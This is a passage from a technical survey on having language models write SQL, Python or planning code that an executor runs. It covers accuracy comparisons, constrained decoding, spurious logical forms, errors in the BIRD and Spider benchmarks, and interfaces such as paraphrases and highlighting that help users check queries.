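
The gains from 2023 depended on a model that was bad at arithmetic. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems and measured 95.0% with both chain of thought and programs. Lyu and colleagues report an even larger gain for GPT-4 on GSM8K than for the weaker model, from 64.9% with chain of thought to 95.0% with programs, but the low chain-of-thought score probably reflects the prompt or the scoring rather than GPT-4's ability.

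Three later studies compare prose reasoning with running a program. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on several kinds of problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 grade-school problems and on versions of them with different names and numbers. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 algorithmic tasks, such as long arithmetic, finding routes through networks and hard optimization problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where a study tried several kinds of program, the table gives the best result among them.

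| Study | Task | Prose reasoning | Program and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutakh | Grade-school word problems | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| He and Wang | Grade-school word problems that give the answer and ask for a missing number | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| He and Wang | Grade-school word problems with very large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| He and Wang | Zebra puzzles | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| He and Wang | Drawing conclusions from statements in ordinary English | 81.8 | 27.4 |
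| Tong and colleagues | Algorithmic tasks | 17.2 | 48.8 |

The gain has disappeared on ordinary word problems. Kutakh suggests that the model now does this arithmetic reliably by itself, while a wrong translation into code still produces a wrong answer. Changing the names and numbers in the problems made 31 correct answers wrong for programs and 18 for prose, though the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. In one problem that caused trouble, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, buys 60 more cannolis, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has. A program can use only one reading, and a user can at least see which one by checking whether it contains `60 - 40` or `100 - 40`.

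Programs still help where there is a lot to compute or search. A zebra puzzle gives a list of clues for working out who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. With six houses there are 720 ways to arrange each feature, so six features allow 720⁶ combinations, about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A constraint solver can try a value and backtrack if it reaches a contradiction, but He and Wang observed that GPT-4o tended to deduce step by step and seldom used trial and error. They conclude that solvers help only when a problem leaves little unstated and requires a large search. The size of the gain depended on the prompt. When the prompt had no worked example of how to turn each sentence into code, GPT-4o's Python programs solved only 38.1% of the puzzles.

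Tong and colleagues separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. The models solved each task in prose, then wrote a program and simulated it themselves, and then Python ran the same program. Simulation raised accuracy by only 0.15 points, to 17.4%, which could easily be chance. Running the program in Python raised it by a further 31.5 points. Python was right and the simulation wrong in 33.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 1.6%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from executing the code.

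In planning, strong models no longer need the executor to find the answer. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks in PDDL, with no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. The tasks were already in PDDL, so the experiment did not test translation from ordinary language.

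A conventional program called VAL checked every plan. This suggests another way to divide the work, in which the model proposes both the goal z and the plan y, the user checks z, and a program confirms that y achieves z in the context c. The execution premise y = ⟦z⟧_c then becomes "y satisfies z in c", and the answer is as well supported as if a planner had found it. This works when any valid plan will do, but not when the user wants the shortest one, because confirming that a plan works does not rule out a shorter plan. Conventional planners also need much less computation, since they can solve some of these tasks in seconds on one processor.

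None of these studies used models as strong as those available at the end of 2026, so the set of tasks on which an executor improves accuracy has probably shrunk further. For easier tasks, the reason to use the split is now that it lets the user check the answer. In Kutakh's experiment, a user would have lost 0.7 points of accuracy but gained a program to inspect, which is worthwhile only if the user would actually inspect it. Some systems still make many more translation errors than a 0.7-point loss would suggest, as the text-to-SQL scores on BIRD show.

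### Programs with neural steps

Many systems keep only part of the split. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ViperGPT, in which a language model answers questions about images by writing Python that calls vision models. To answer whether a photograph shows enough chairs for the people in it, the program might call one model to find the chairs and another to find the people, then compare the counts. A reader can check that the program counts the right things and compares them correctly, but reading the code doesn't show whether the vision models found every chair. The interface can help the reader check this by drawing a box around each detected object, because most people can see at once whether a chair has no box.

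Database queries can contain neural steps too. A shop could count its favorable reviews with a condition such as `WHERE model('Is this review positive?', text) = 'yes'`. The result then depends on the called model M as well as on the form and the data, so y = ⟦z⟧_c becomes y = ⟦z⟧_(c,M). If M's output varies, running the same query again may give a different number. Even a correctly written query can give a very inaccurate count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are positive and the model misjudges 5% of each kind. On average, the query will count 140 reviews as positive, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. The user can still check the query's filters, joins and arithmetic, but has to inspect a sample of the model's judgements to estimate how often they are wrong.

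In Chain of Code, also covered in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a language model writes a program that mixes real code with pseudocode, then emulates the lines that an interpreter cannot run. The result looks like an ordinary program, but the executor's guarantee covers only the lines that a real interpreter ran. Simulated code failed in the experiment by Tong and colleagues, which suggests that this difference matters, so an interface should mark the lines that the model emulated.

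Other systems let the model switch between prose and code. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) compared four such models with matching models trained to reason at length in prose. Three of the four did better on average over eight tasks, and they used 10% to 81% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). A user can rerun each piece of code and check its output. But the prose determines how the model uses that output, and the final answer may not follow from it.

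In *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*, Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025) drop the executor. They consider full translation into a formal language a bottleneck, so they have the model define symbols for the relevant quantities and reason in a mix of symbols and words. This raised GPT-4o's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 50.2% to 55.4%. The symbols may make the reasoning easier to follow, but the model still produces the answer itself, so a user has to treat the text like any other chain of thought.

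### A verifier that contains a language model

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tries to make written reasoning executable without a formal language. A model writes its solution as a series of operations, without revealing the answer or any intermediate numbers. A separate verifier receives the operations but not the original problem. In the verifier, a language model interprets each operation, and conventional tools do the arithmetic and match rules. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if the verifier reaches the correct answer.

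The main measure is the share of the model's right answers that the verifier also reaches from the steps alone. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the steps, this share averaged 98.1% on GSM8K but only 38.5% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step general-knowledge questions. Yang attributes the low figure to the need to look up outside facts, which the steps cannot contain, so the problem lies in the facts, as it does with the pear question.

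In *TRUE*, a user can still check the calculations but not the interpretation of the steps. If a step is vague, the verifier's language model may fill in a meaning, and the user has no formal text to check it against. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the verifier reached the right answer in 24.6% of the cases that one small model had got wrong. The model's steps may have been sound and its calculations wrong, or the verifier may have repaired faulty steps. The test also requires a known correct answer, so it can help researchers find out which kinds of explanation are complete, but it cannot tell a user whether a new answer is right.

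### References to data inside ordinary text

The split can also apply to parts of a text. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had language models write reports in which references stand in for values from a data file. In a summary of a basketball game, the model writes `{{ visitor.city }}` and conventional software replaces it with "Portland". Each reference is a very small logical form, and the executor does little more than look up a value. Checking is still easier, because a reader who points at a number in the finished text can see which entry it came from without searching a large table. The researchers judged more than 99.5% of the references in 20 such summaries to be correct.

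They then asked 60 people to decide whether summaries contained an error. Each person read four summaries, two with visible references. The researchers had created the errors by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most 2. People were equally likely to identify errors with and without visible references, but the references reduced the average time by 20%, and people rated the task 14% easier with them.

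The experiment only covered wrong numbers, which are the errors such references help with most. A reader can check each inserted value but not the words around it. For example, a sentence could take a player's 30 points from the right cell and add that they "turned the game around", which a reader couldn't confirm or refute from the table. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the surrounding text can still be wrong. The model can also put a calculation inside a reference, such as adding two quarters to get a half-time score, and a reader can check it like a short query.

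### Tasks that fail the test

Judging whether a film review is positive does not suit the split, because the only short program that expresses the request is one that calls a neural model, which then makes the whole judgment. A program could instead count words such as "wonderful" and "terrible", but that is a different request, since a positive review can contain "terrible" and a sarcastic one can contain "wonderful".

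Reasoning from ordinary English can fail in the same way, even when the conclusion follows from the statements, because people leave out connecting rules that seem obvious. A program that omits one of these rules cannot reach the conclusion, which is why GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 27.4% when He and Wang had it translate such problems into Prolog, a logic programming language.

Zebra puzzles meet the criteria for statement, facts and work, but not for checking. A person can check the finished arrangement of houses against each clue. Since each puzzle has only one solution, an arrangement that satisfies every clue must be correct, and checking it this way is faster than reading the constraint program. The solver is still worth using for its accuracy.

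Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend doesn't suit the split because no database contains what the defendant will do next. A court could adopt a formula that adds points for age and previous convictions, and an executor would calculate the score exactly. A lawyer could confirm the score by checking the formula and the court records. But the form specifies only how to calculate the score. Finding out whether such scores predict reoffending requires comparing many earlier defendants' scores with what they went on to do.

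## Getting a usable logical form from the model

The builder of a two-stage system has to choose a formal language, keep the model's output well formed, train the model and run the logical forms it writes. These decisions affect how often the logical forms are right, and the choice of language also affects how easily a user can check them.

### Choosing the formal language

A more expressive language covers more questions but gives the reader more to check:

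| Language | What it can express | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Question types that the builder foresaw | The choice of template and the values in its blanks |
| Small query language | Combinations of perhaps 10 to 30 operations | Each operation and how they fit together |
| Full SQL | Most questions with an exact answer in a set of linked tables | Also joins, grouping, missing values and the engine's own rules |
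| Python | Any computation | Also loops, library functions and whatever the program reads or changes |

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) uses a small language model to turn questions about an image classifier into SQL queries. The queries run on a database that records which objects in each image mattered to the classifier's decision. A user can ask, for example, what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. Vasu and Mangannavar wrote 24 SQL templates, generated 50,000 question–query pairs from them and trained the model, Gemma 2 9B, on the pairs. On 500 new questions of the same types, 95.2% of the model's queries returned the right result.

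A further test used 300 questions that had unfamiliar wording or needed SQL operations found in none of the templates. The model's queries ran 99.3% of the time, but only 35.0% returned the right result. Fifteen questions needed window functions, which SQL uses for tasks such as ranking. All fifteen queries ran, but none was right, because the model writes the closest template when no template fits.

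Vasu and Mangannavar call this a form of graceful degradation, but an error message would be better for a user who wants to verify an answer. GLARE responds with a written summary, statistics and example images instead of the SQL, so the user may not notice that the system has answered a different question. Atlas expedition's *Naive Text-to-SQL Failure Modes*, a guide compiled from other sources, describes systems that offer a fixed set of business measures and do return an error for anything else.

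A small query language lets the model combine operations in ways that the builder didn't list in advance. The language in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (Cheng and Lapata, 2018) can find all things of a type, filter them, count them and pick those with the highest or lowest value of a property. For example, "the highest mountain" becomes `argmax(findAll(mountain), altitude)`, with the property name shortened here. A reader can learn the whole language in a few minutes, but it has no operation for averages, so it can't express a question about the average height of mountains.

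The system doesn't need a special database to run a small language. Berant and colleagues give an SQL translation for every operation in lambda DCS, the notation of the Olympic example. The question of which city hosted the first Games in the table looks like this in each language:

| Language | Form |
|---|---|
| Lambda DCS | `R[City].argmin(Record, Year)` |
| SQL | `SELECT City FROM Games WHERE Year = (SELECT MIN(Year) FROM Games)` |

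However, their version of lambda DCS works on only one table at a time. Full SQL can combine tables, but readers easily miss errors in queries that do. *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request for the name of each aircraft and the number of flights it has completed. Suppose the database lists a Boeing with no flights and an Airbus with one. A query that links the two tables with `JOIN` returns only the Airbus, because an ordinary join drops every aircraft without a matching flight. `LEFT JOIN` keeps the Boeing, but the query must then count flight numbers instead of rows to report zero flights for it. Someone who knows some SQL could easily read the `JOIN` version and approve it.

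Python can express things that are awkward in SQL, such as a simulation or a calculation that repeats until it converges. It can also delete files or fetch a web page, so a builder has to run it in a restricted environment. A three-line Python program may be easier to read than a nested query, but Python doesn't limit how long a program can be. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) instead extends SQL with neural steps, like the review condition described earlier, to cover questions that SQL alone cannot express.

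If users will check the logical forms, it is usually best to use the smallest language that covers their questions and have the system refuse all others.

### Blocking ill-formed output

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setup it takes the one with the highest score. *Constrained decoding* adds a step before the choice. Ordinary software works out which tokens could continue the unfinished form and rules out the rest. If s is the model's score for a token, the adjusted score is

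s′ = s + m, where m = 0 for a permitted token and m = −∞ for any other

so the model can never choose a token that would break the form.

Nam and Lee (2024), in *Semantic Parsing with Candidate Expressions for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, apply this to questions about a large collection of facts. One question asks when Cary Grant became a citizen of the United States. The right form looks up the relation "country of citizenship" between Grant and the United States and returns its "start time", June 26, 1942. The parser builds it as follows:

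1. The form starts as a single blank for the result. Only functions that return a result can fill it. The model chooses one that looks up a detail of a relation, which creates four new blanks: the relation, the detail and two entities.
2. The database has 363 relations, and only a token that begins the name of one of them can come next. The model chooses "country".
3. The relations include "country of citizenship" and "country for sport", so "of" and "for" can follow. "With" cannot, because no relation's name begins that way.
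4. When the name is complete, the model moves to the next blank. It stops when no blanks remain.

The constraints helped most when the parser had few examples to learn from. With 94 training examples, they raised accuracy on held-out questions from 28.6% to 36.8%. With all 94,376, they raised it only from 92.1% to 93.0%, and all of that gain came from the lists of valid names, because the model had already learned the grammar by itself.

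About 7% of the answers were still wrong, even though the forms obeyed every rule. Constrained decoding allows both "country for sport" and "country of citizenship", and both "start time" and "end time", so the model can still choose the wrong one. It also cannot list every valid number, so a form with the wrong year can pass.

Many systems let the model write a query freely, then run it and return any error message to the model for another attempt. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. Without retries, some queries failed because they referred to tables or columns that didn't exist. Retrying fixed these errors. It didn't fix queries that ran but meant the wrong thing, for instance because the model had confused two columns with similar names, since these produced no error message.

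An odd-looking result sometimes indicates a wrong query. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that wrong queries commonly ran but returned only zeros, missing values or nothing, often because the model lacked information about the values in the tables. A system can flag such results for review, though zero is sometimes the right answer.

### What training on answers rewards

A parser trained on answers alone gets credit for every form that returns the right answer. In the notation used earlier, where p(z | x, c) is the probability that the parser gives to form z, the probability of answering y is

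p(y | x, c) = Σ p(z | x, c), summed over all z with ⟦z⟧_c = y

and training adjusts the model to raise this sum. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a form that means what the question means from one that gives the same answer by accident.

In the USL A-League example, suppose the parser assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct league query and 0.3 to the spurious cup query, and no other candidate returns 2004. The probability of the right answer is then 0.4. Nam and Lee give the formula for the training update, which weights each successful form by its share of this total. The league query gets 0.1/0.4 = 25% of the weight and the cup query gets 75%, so the update favors the form that was already more probable. If the parser always chose the cup query, p(y | x, c) would be 1 and training on this example would no longer change the parser.

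Other examples counteract the habit of looking up cup results, because it gives wrong answers on most tables. This correction is weakest for yes-or-no questions, where a form with the wrong meaning can easily return the right answer. Nam and Lee observed the consequences when they trained parsers on KQA Pro, which includes many yes-or-no questions, and Overnight, where the answers are usually sets of values. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The parsers in the "answers" columns were also trained at the start on just 94 annotated forms for KQA Pro and 84 for Overnight.

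| Constraints during decoding | KQA Pro, forms | KQA Pro, answers | Overnight, forms | Overnight, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 72.3 |
| Grammar and types | 91.8 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Grammar, types and valid names | 92.6 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |

On KQA Pro, grammar and type constraints slightly lowered the accuracy of the parser that learned from answers. The constraints helped it find more forms that returned the right answer during training, but too many of these were spurious. Adding the lists of valid names removed enough bad candidates that the constraints raised accuracy instead.

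Cheng and Lapata try to filter out spurious forms with a second model, which estimates how likely the original question is given only the form. A form about cup results should make a question about the A-League improbable, so the system can give that form less weight. But the second model learns from the same imperfect candidate forms, so they let it influence the parser only late in training.

People can also supply the missing information. Berant and colleagues showed users explanations of a parser's seven best candidates and kept the forms that at least two of three users had marked as correct. For those questions, they changed the training formula to sum over only these forms. In the A-League example, only the league query would get credit.

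They compared parsers trained with and without the marks and tested them on separate questions that users had also marked:

| Training questions | Of these, with marked forms | Correct forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,650 | 0 | 41.8% |
| 1,650 | 1,650 | 49.8% |
| 11,000 | 0 | 49.5% |
| 11,000 | 1,650 | 51.6% |

The marks raised the share of correct forms by 8 points on the small training set, so training on 1,650 questions with marked forms worked about as well as training on 11,000 with answers only. On the full set, the marks added only 2.1 points. The test questions were probably easier than average, since each had a candidate that users accepted. The parser was also pre-neural, so the gain may differ for a current language model.

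The underlying problem also arises wherever the reward depends only on the result. Atlas expedition lists ExCoT, a method that uses this kind of reward to train language models to write SQL.

### Getting the same answer twice

The execution premise treats the answer as a fixed function of the form and the context, y = ⟦z⟧_c. If a user reruns a form to check an answer and gets something else, one of these is often the reason:

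- **Changing data.** A sales database may gain rows between the first run and the second. The form is the same but c is not. The system can save a copy of the data or record which version it used.
- **Ties.** A query that sorts drivers by speed and keeps one row returns a single driver even if two are equally fast, and SQL lets the engine choose which. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* counts such a query as correct whether or not it allows for ties. For a user it is safer to return all the tied rows.
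- **Unordered rows.** Without an `ORDER BY` clause, an engine can return rows in any order. A query that keeps "the first five" may pick a different five next time.
- **The current time.** A query that refers to today's date can change its answer overnight. Putting the actual date into the form fixes this and also tells the reader which day the answer describes.
- **Random numbers and outside services.** A Python program can draw a random sample or call a website. The builder can fix the random seed and save whatever the website returned.

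Missing values, which SQL writes as `NULL`, cause a related problem. A given engine treats them consistently, but often not as the reader expects. If three patients have the values 10, 20 and `NULL`, SQL ignores the third patient and gives an average of 15. Engines also sort missing values differently. In ascending order, SQLite puts them first and PostgreSQL puts them last, so a query that finds the lowest value by sorting can give a different answer after a company moves its data from one to the other.

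Two errors that Jin and colleagues found in BIRD's reference queries show how such details affect answers. One query looks for the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, but the database stores lap times as text. Text sorting compares the first characters first, so a lap of over eleven minutes counts as faster than one of two minutes. The mistake didn't change the answer on the original data, so Jin and colleagues had to add a lap of 11:00.365 to expose it. Other queries compute a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, so they count someone born in December 2000 as 26 on January 1, 2026, eleven months early.

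Even if the executor is repeatable, the model may write a different logical form when someone asks the same question again. In one case in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, a DeepSeek model gave two different responses for the same table structure. Anyone who wants to reuse a checked answer should save its logical form and rerun that instead of asking the question again.

### How often current systems write the right query

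The best systems now get about 80% on BIRD. Dave and colleagues report 81.67%, and The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives 80.04% for a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower, at about 72.8% and 70.9%. Data engineers and database students reached 92.96%, according to BIRD. The leading models at the end of 2026 are newer than any of these and may do better.

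Spider 2.0 uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and some of its tasks need over 100 lines of SQL. When Spider 2.0 was released, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% on the original Spider, which has much simpler databases. The best system on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard now scores 90.31% on the version called Spider 2.0-Snow.

Much of that progress came from the software around the model, which can explore the database, try out queries and revise them. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 25.78% with the benchmark's own basic agent, 38.39% with Chat2DB-Agent and 61.43% with WindAgent.

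The 90.31% probably overstates how often a user would receive a correct logical form. XLANG Lab asks for result files, not SQL, so a correct answer counts regardless of which query produced it. It has also published the correct answers for all the tasks, so developers could tune a system to them.

When a query is wrong, the database seldom reports a problem. Atlas expedition puts the share of wrong queries that run without a warning at about 97%. That figure is second-hand, and the share depends on the system, but the GLARE experiment found a similar one. Of the 300 unfamiliar questions, about 195 got a wrong result, and only two of those queries failed to run, so 99% of the errors were silent.

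Queries that fail to run mostly have simple faults. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes a study of 4,602 incorrect queries in which schema errors, such as a wrong table or column, accounted for over 80% of the queries that failed to run. Silent errors come more from misunderstanding. In *PV-SQL* (2026), GPT-4o classified the failures of six language models on BIRD, attributing 33.9% to mistakes in putting the query together and most of the others to a misreading of the database or the question. People checked 100 of these classifications and found 88% correct, so the shares are approximate.

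### Scores against faulty reference queries

All these scores depend on reference answers, and many of the queries that produce those answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 500 question–query pairs from the training data of each of two popular datasets and found errors in 36.6% of the Spider pairs and 54.4% of the BIRD pairs. Harder questions had more errors. In Spider, 13.1% of the easy pairs were wrong, compared with 64.3% of the hardest. The Spider errors remained even though the dataset's creators had spent more than 450 hours reviewing their data.

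Models learn these errors. The faulty aircraft query comes from Spider's training data, which contains more than 150 pairs with the same mistake. Yang and colleagues gave three leading systems ten similar questions, and all three used the wrong join every time. After being retrained on corrected pairs, the systems wrote the right queries. Training on forms instead of answers therefore removes the reward for spurious forms only if the annotated forms are correct.

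Faulty references also distort test scores, raising some and lowering others. When Yang and colleagues corrected the test data as well and retested six systems, every score fell, by between 5.6 and 23.9 points. One system, DAIL-SQL, dropped from 83.7% to 61.8% on Spider, which suggests that it had often received credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes. But when Jin and colleagues corrected their 100 BIRD examples, 12 of 16 systems improved. The corrections covered unclear questions and background notes as well as queries, which gave the systems better information. Some correct answers had also been marked wrong. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query turned a failure by CHESS into a success, and in 11 of them CHESS had written a query that matched the corrected one.

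The corrections also changed the systems' ranking. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A builder who relies on the BIRD leaderboard may pick the wrong system, and a score of 80% could be well above or below the true share of correct queries. The same applies to Spider 2.0-Snow, although its maintainers updated their reference queries after the audit by Jin and colleagues.

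Even a corrected benchmark may be easier than real use, because its creators choose questions that SQL can answer. Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026), in *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, described a database to 80 students in general terms and gave them broad problems, such as deciding which researchers to work with. The students wrote 887 questions, of which only 36% had a single clear translation into SQL, 49% were ambiguous and 15% had no translation. One student asked for the five departments with the least diversity, without saying what kind of diversity or how to measure it.

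People asking a routine question about a database they know well would probably be more precise. But learning SQL did not seem to help the students, whose questions were clear 36.5% of the time before their SQL lectures and 35.6% afterwards.

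## Explaining the logical form to someone who cannot read it

Most people who want answers from a database cannot read SQL, and fewer still can read lambda DCS. When Berant and colleagues showed crowd workers nothing but lambda DCS queries, the workers could not tell which ones were correct. For such users, a logical form is useful only if the system can present it in another way. Researchers have tried several, shown here for the Olympic query `max(R[Year].Country.Greece)`:

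| Method | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "maximum of values in column Year where column Country is Greece" |
| Provenance highlighting | The table of Games, with marks on the Greek rows and their years |
| Intermediate results | The two Greek rows, then the years 1896 and 2004, then 2004 |
| Editable steps | A short sentence for each step, which the user can correct |

### Building a sentence along with the query

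A *paraphrase* is a rendering of the logical form in ordinary language. Berant and colleagues produce theirs by attaching an English phrase to each of the grammar rules that their parser uses to assemble queries. The parser therefore builds the query and the sentence side by side:

| Query so far | Sentence so far |
|---|---|
| `Greece` | Greece |
| `Country.Greece` | where column Country is Greece |
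| `R[Year].Country.Greece` | value in column Year where column Country is Greece |
| `max(R[Year].Country.Greece)` | maximum of values in column Year where column Country is Greece |

The rule for `max`, for example, puts "maximum of" in front of the phrase that describes the values. The grammar's builders have to write a phrase for each operation but nothing specific to any table, so the grammar also works on tables they never saw.

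The sentences are clumsy because Berant and colleagues wanted them to name the columns and rows involved. Naming them helps with a question such as "Who has won the least amount of medals?" The parser's first choice was a query for the nation with the lowest value in the column Bronze, but a user who read the explanations chose the query for the lowest value in the column Total.

A neural model that writes SQL directly doesn't go through such a derivation. But SQL has its own grammar, so software can parse the finished query and translate each clause by rule.

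### Marking the cells that the query used

Database researchers call a record of the data behind a result its *provenance*. Berant and colleagues define three sets of table cells for a query Q on a table T and mark each set differently:

| Set | Contents | Cells for the Olympic query | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_O | Cells that the query returns, or from which it computes the result | 1896 and 2004 in the Greek rows | Coloured |
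| P_E | Cells that any part of the query returns | The same two years and both "Greece" cells | Framed |
| P_C | All cells in the columns concerned | The whole Year and Country columns | Lit |

The sets are nested, so P_O ⊆ P_E ⊆ P_C. To find the middle one, the software splits the query into its parts and collects the output of each:

P_E(Q, T) = ⋃ P_O(Q′, T), over all subqueries Q′ of Q

In the Olympic example, `Country.Greece` contributes the two "Greece" cells and `R[Year].Country.Greece` contributes the two years. The City column stays unmarked because the query doesn't use it.

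The display colours both 1896 and 2004 because `max` compares them, although only 2004 is the answer. It also changes the column heading from "Year" to "MAX(Year)". A user needs to notice the heading, since a query with `min` would colour the same cells but return 1896.

Highlighting makes some errors obvious. In one example, the question is how many more ships sank in Lake Huron than in Lake Erie. A wrong candidate subtracts the count for Lake Superior instead, so the display frames "Lake Superior", which isn't in the question, but not "Lake Erie".

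Queries with different meanings can also produce identical highlights. Berant and colleagues describe two queries over a table of footballers. One selects values above 4 in the Games column, and the other selects values that are at least 5 and below 17. Both highlight the same cells because no player in the table has 17 or more games, but their paraphrases differ. Only the paraphrase can expose a spurious form that happens to use the same cells as the correct one, because it describes what the query would do on any table, while highlighting shows what it did on one.

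A large table doesn't fit on the screen, so the system shows a sample of three rows: one with a coloured cell, one with a framed cell but no coloured one, and one with only lit cells. For a question about Madagascar's highest growth rate, the sample contained two rows for Madagascar and one for Burkina Faso. The sample illustrates the query, but the user can no longer check the answer by looking through the data.

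### How well crowd workers chose between queries

Berant and colleagues tested the paraphrases and highlights on 35 crowd workers, who had to be adults living in an English-speaking country but didn't need any technical knowledge. Each worker received 20 of 405 questions about Wikipedia tables. For each question, the worker saw explanations of the parser's top seven queries in random order and marked the correct one, or "None" if all seven were wrong. Workers chose correctly 78.4% of the time.

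The table shows how often the system ended up with a correct query in the 700 trials:

| Who chose the query | Correct queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 260 | 37.1% |
| Worker | 312 | 44.6% |
| Worker, with the parser's first choice as a fallback after "None" | 341 | 48.7% |
| Ceiling: at least one of the seven was correct | 392 | 56.0% |

People who couldn't read the queries chose the correct one more often than the parser that generated them. When a correct query was available, they chose it in 312 of 392 trials (80%).

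In the other 308 trials, which are more worrying for verification, none of the seven queries was correct. The overall success rate implies that workers answered "None" in about 237 of these trials and accepted a wrong query in about 71 (23%).

The fallback returns a correct query in 29 trials where a worker had rejected all seven by mistake, but it also returns a wrong query in the roughly 237 trials where the worker was right to reject them all.

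To measure the effect of highlighting, Berant and colleagues gave ten workers both paraphrases and highlighting, and ten others only the paraphrases. The two groups were equally accurate. Highlighting cut the average time for 20 questions by 34%, from 24.7 to 16.2 minutes. The median fell by only 20%, from 20.7 to 16.6 minutes, so a few slow workers probably account for part of the difference in averages.

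### Explaining and correcting one step at a time

A single sentence is hard to follow when the query is long, and it gives the user no way to fix a mistake. Narechania and colleagues tried to solve both problems with a tool called Debug-It-Yourself, which they present in *DIY* (2021). It splits an SQL query into steps and describes each one with a template. It also shows which words in the question correspond to which parts of the query, and if one of these matches is wrong, the user can choose another table, column or value from a drop-down menu. A small sample of the database lets the user work out the answer by hand and compare. (Small tables can also help people choose between candidate queries by their results.)

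Twelve people tried DIY in an exploratory study. They liked the explanations but wanted more help with complex operations such as joins. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that DIY's sample of the database confused people because it lacked some relevant rows and so gave different results from the full database. It also reports that users can't add a missing clause with the drop-down menus, and that a later experiment found no significant benefit from DIY over writing SQL by hand.

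*Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (Mo, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets users correct a step in words. It answers questions from Freebase, a large collection of facts, using queries in SPARQL, a query language. Suppose someone asks for the official language of the country that contains Al Sharqia Governorate. The system explains its query as two simpler questions: which country contains the governorate, and what is that country's capital? The user can see that "capital" is wrong and ask for the official language instead. A model then turns the new question into the corresponding piece of the query. The system also displays the answer to each simpler question, so the user can see which country it found.

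Mo and colleagues built INSPIRED, a collection of 10,374 such dialogues, to train the models. Software translated each piece of a query into English using templates for 772 relations. Fourteen crowd workers then rewrote the stilted results, shortening them from an average of 17.3 words to 10.7.

Feedback raised the share of queries that exactly matched the reference from 52.3% to 73.5%. This shows how well a model uses correct feedback, but not whether users notice errors, because Mo and colleagues had compared each query with its reference in advance and told the workers what to correct. They had planned a study with live users but had not run it. Even with correct feedback, the number of wrong queries fell by only 44%, so a user who spots a mistake and describes it accurately still has to check the revised query.

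SQLucid, the system that Tian and colleagues built, combines editable steps with the actual data. Fixed rules turn each SQL clause into a sentence. When the user points at the name of a column, the interface opens the right table and highlights that column. When the user clicks on a step, the system runs the query up to that point on the full database. To find the lowest price of a flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, for example, it would run these queries (with the column names shortened):

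| Step | Query behind the intermediate result |
|---|---|
| Take the flight table | `SELECT * FROM flight` |
| Keep flights from Los Angeles to Honolulu | `SELECT * FROM flight WHERE origin = 'Los Angeles' AND destination = 'Honolulu'` |
| Return the lowest price | `SELECT MIN(price) FROM flight WHERE origin = 'Los Angeles' AND destination = 'Honolulu'` |

Users can rewrite a step in their own words, delete it or add another. Tian and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical user who wants to know which airport has the most departures for "the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022". The system writes one query to find the destination and another to find the airport. The explanation of the destination query contains the step "Keep the records where month is January". The user changes this to January through March, adds a step limiting the year to 2022, checks the new explanation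 and is satisfied.

But the airport query still has no date condition, so it counts flights to that destination from the entire database. This is correct only if the dates in the request apply to the destination's popularity and not to the airport's flights. The user in the example doesn't consider which of these the dates apply to. A missing step is easy to overlook because every sentence of the explanation can be right while the explanation as a whole describes the wrong query.

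Edits can go wrong too, because a model interprets what the user types. In tests, it produced exactly the right clause 90.6% of the time.

### Comparing SQLucid with other tools

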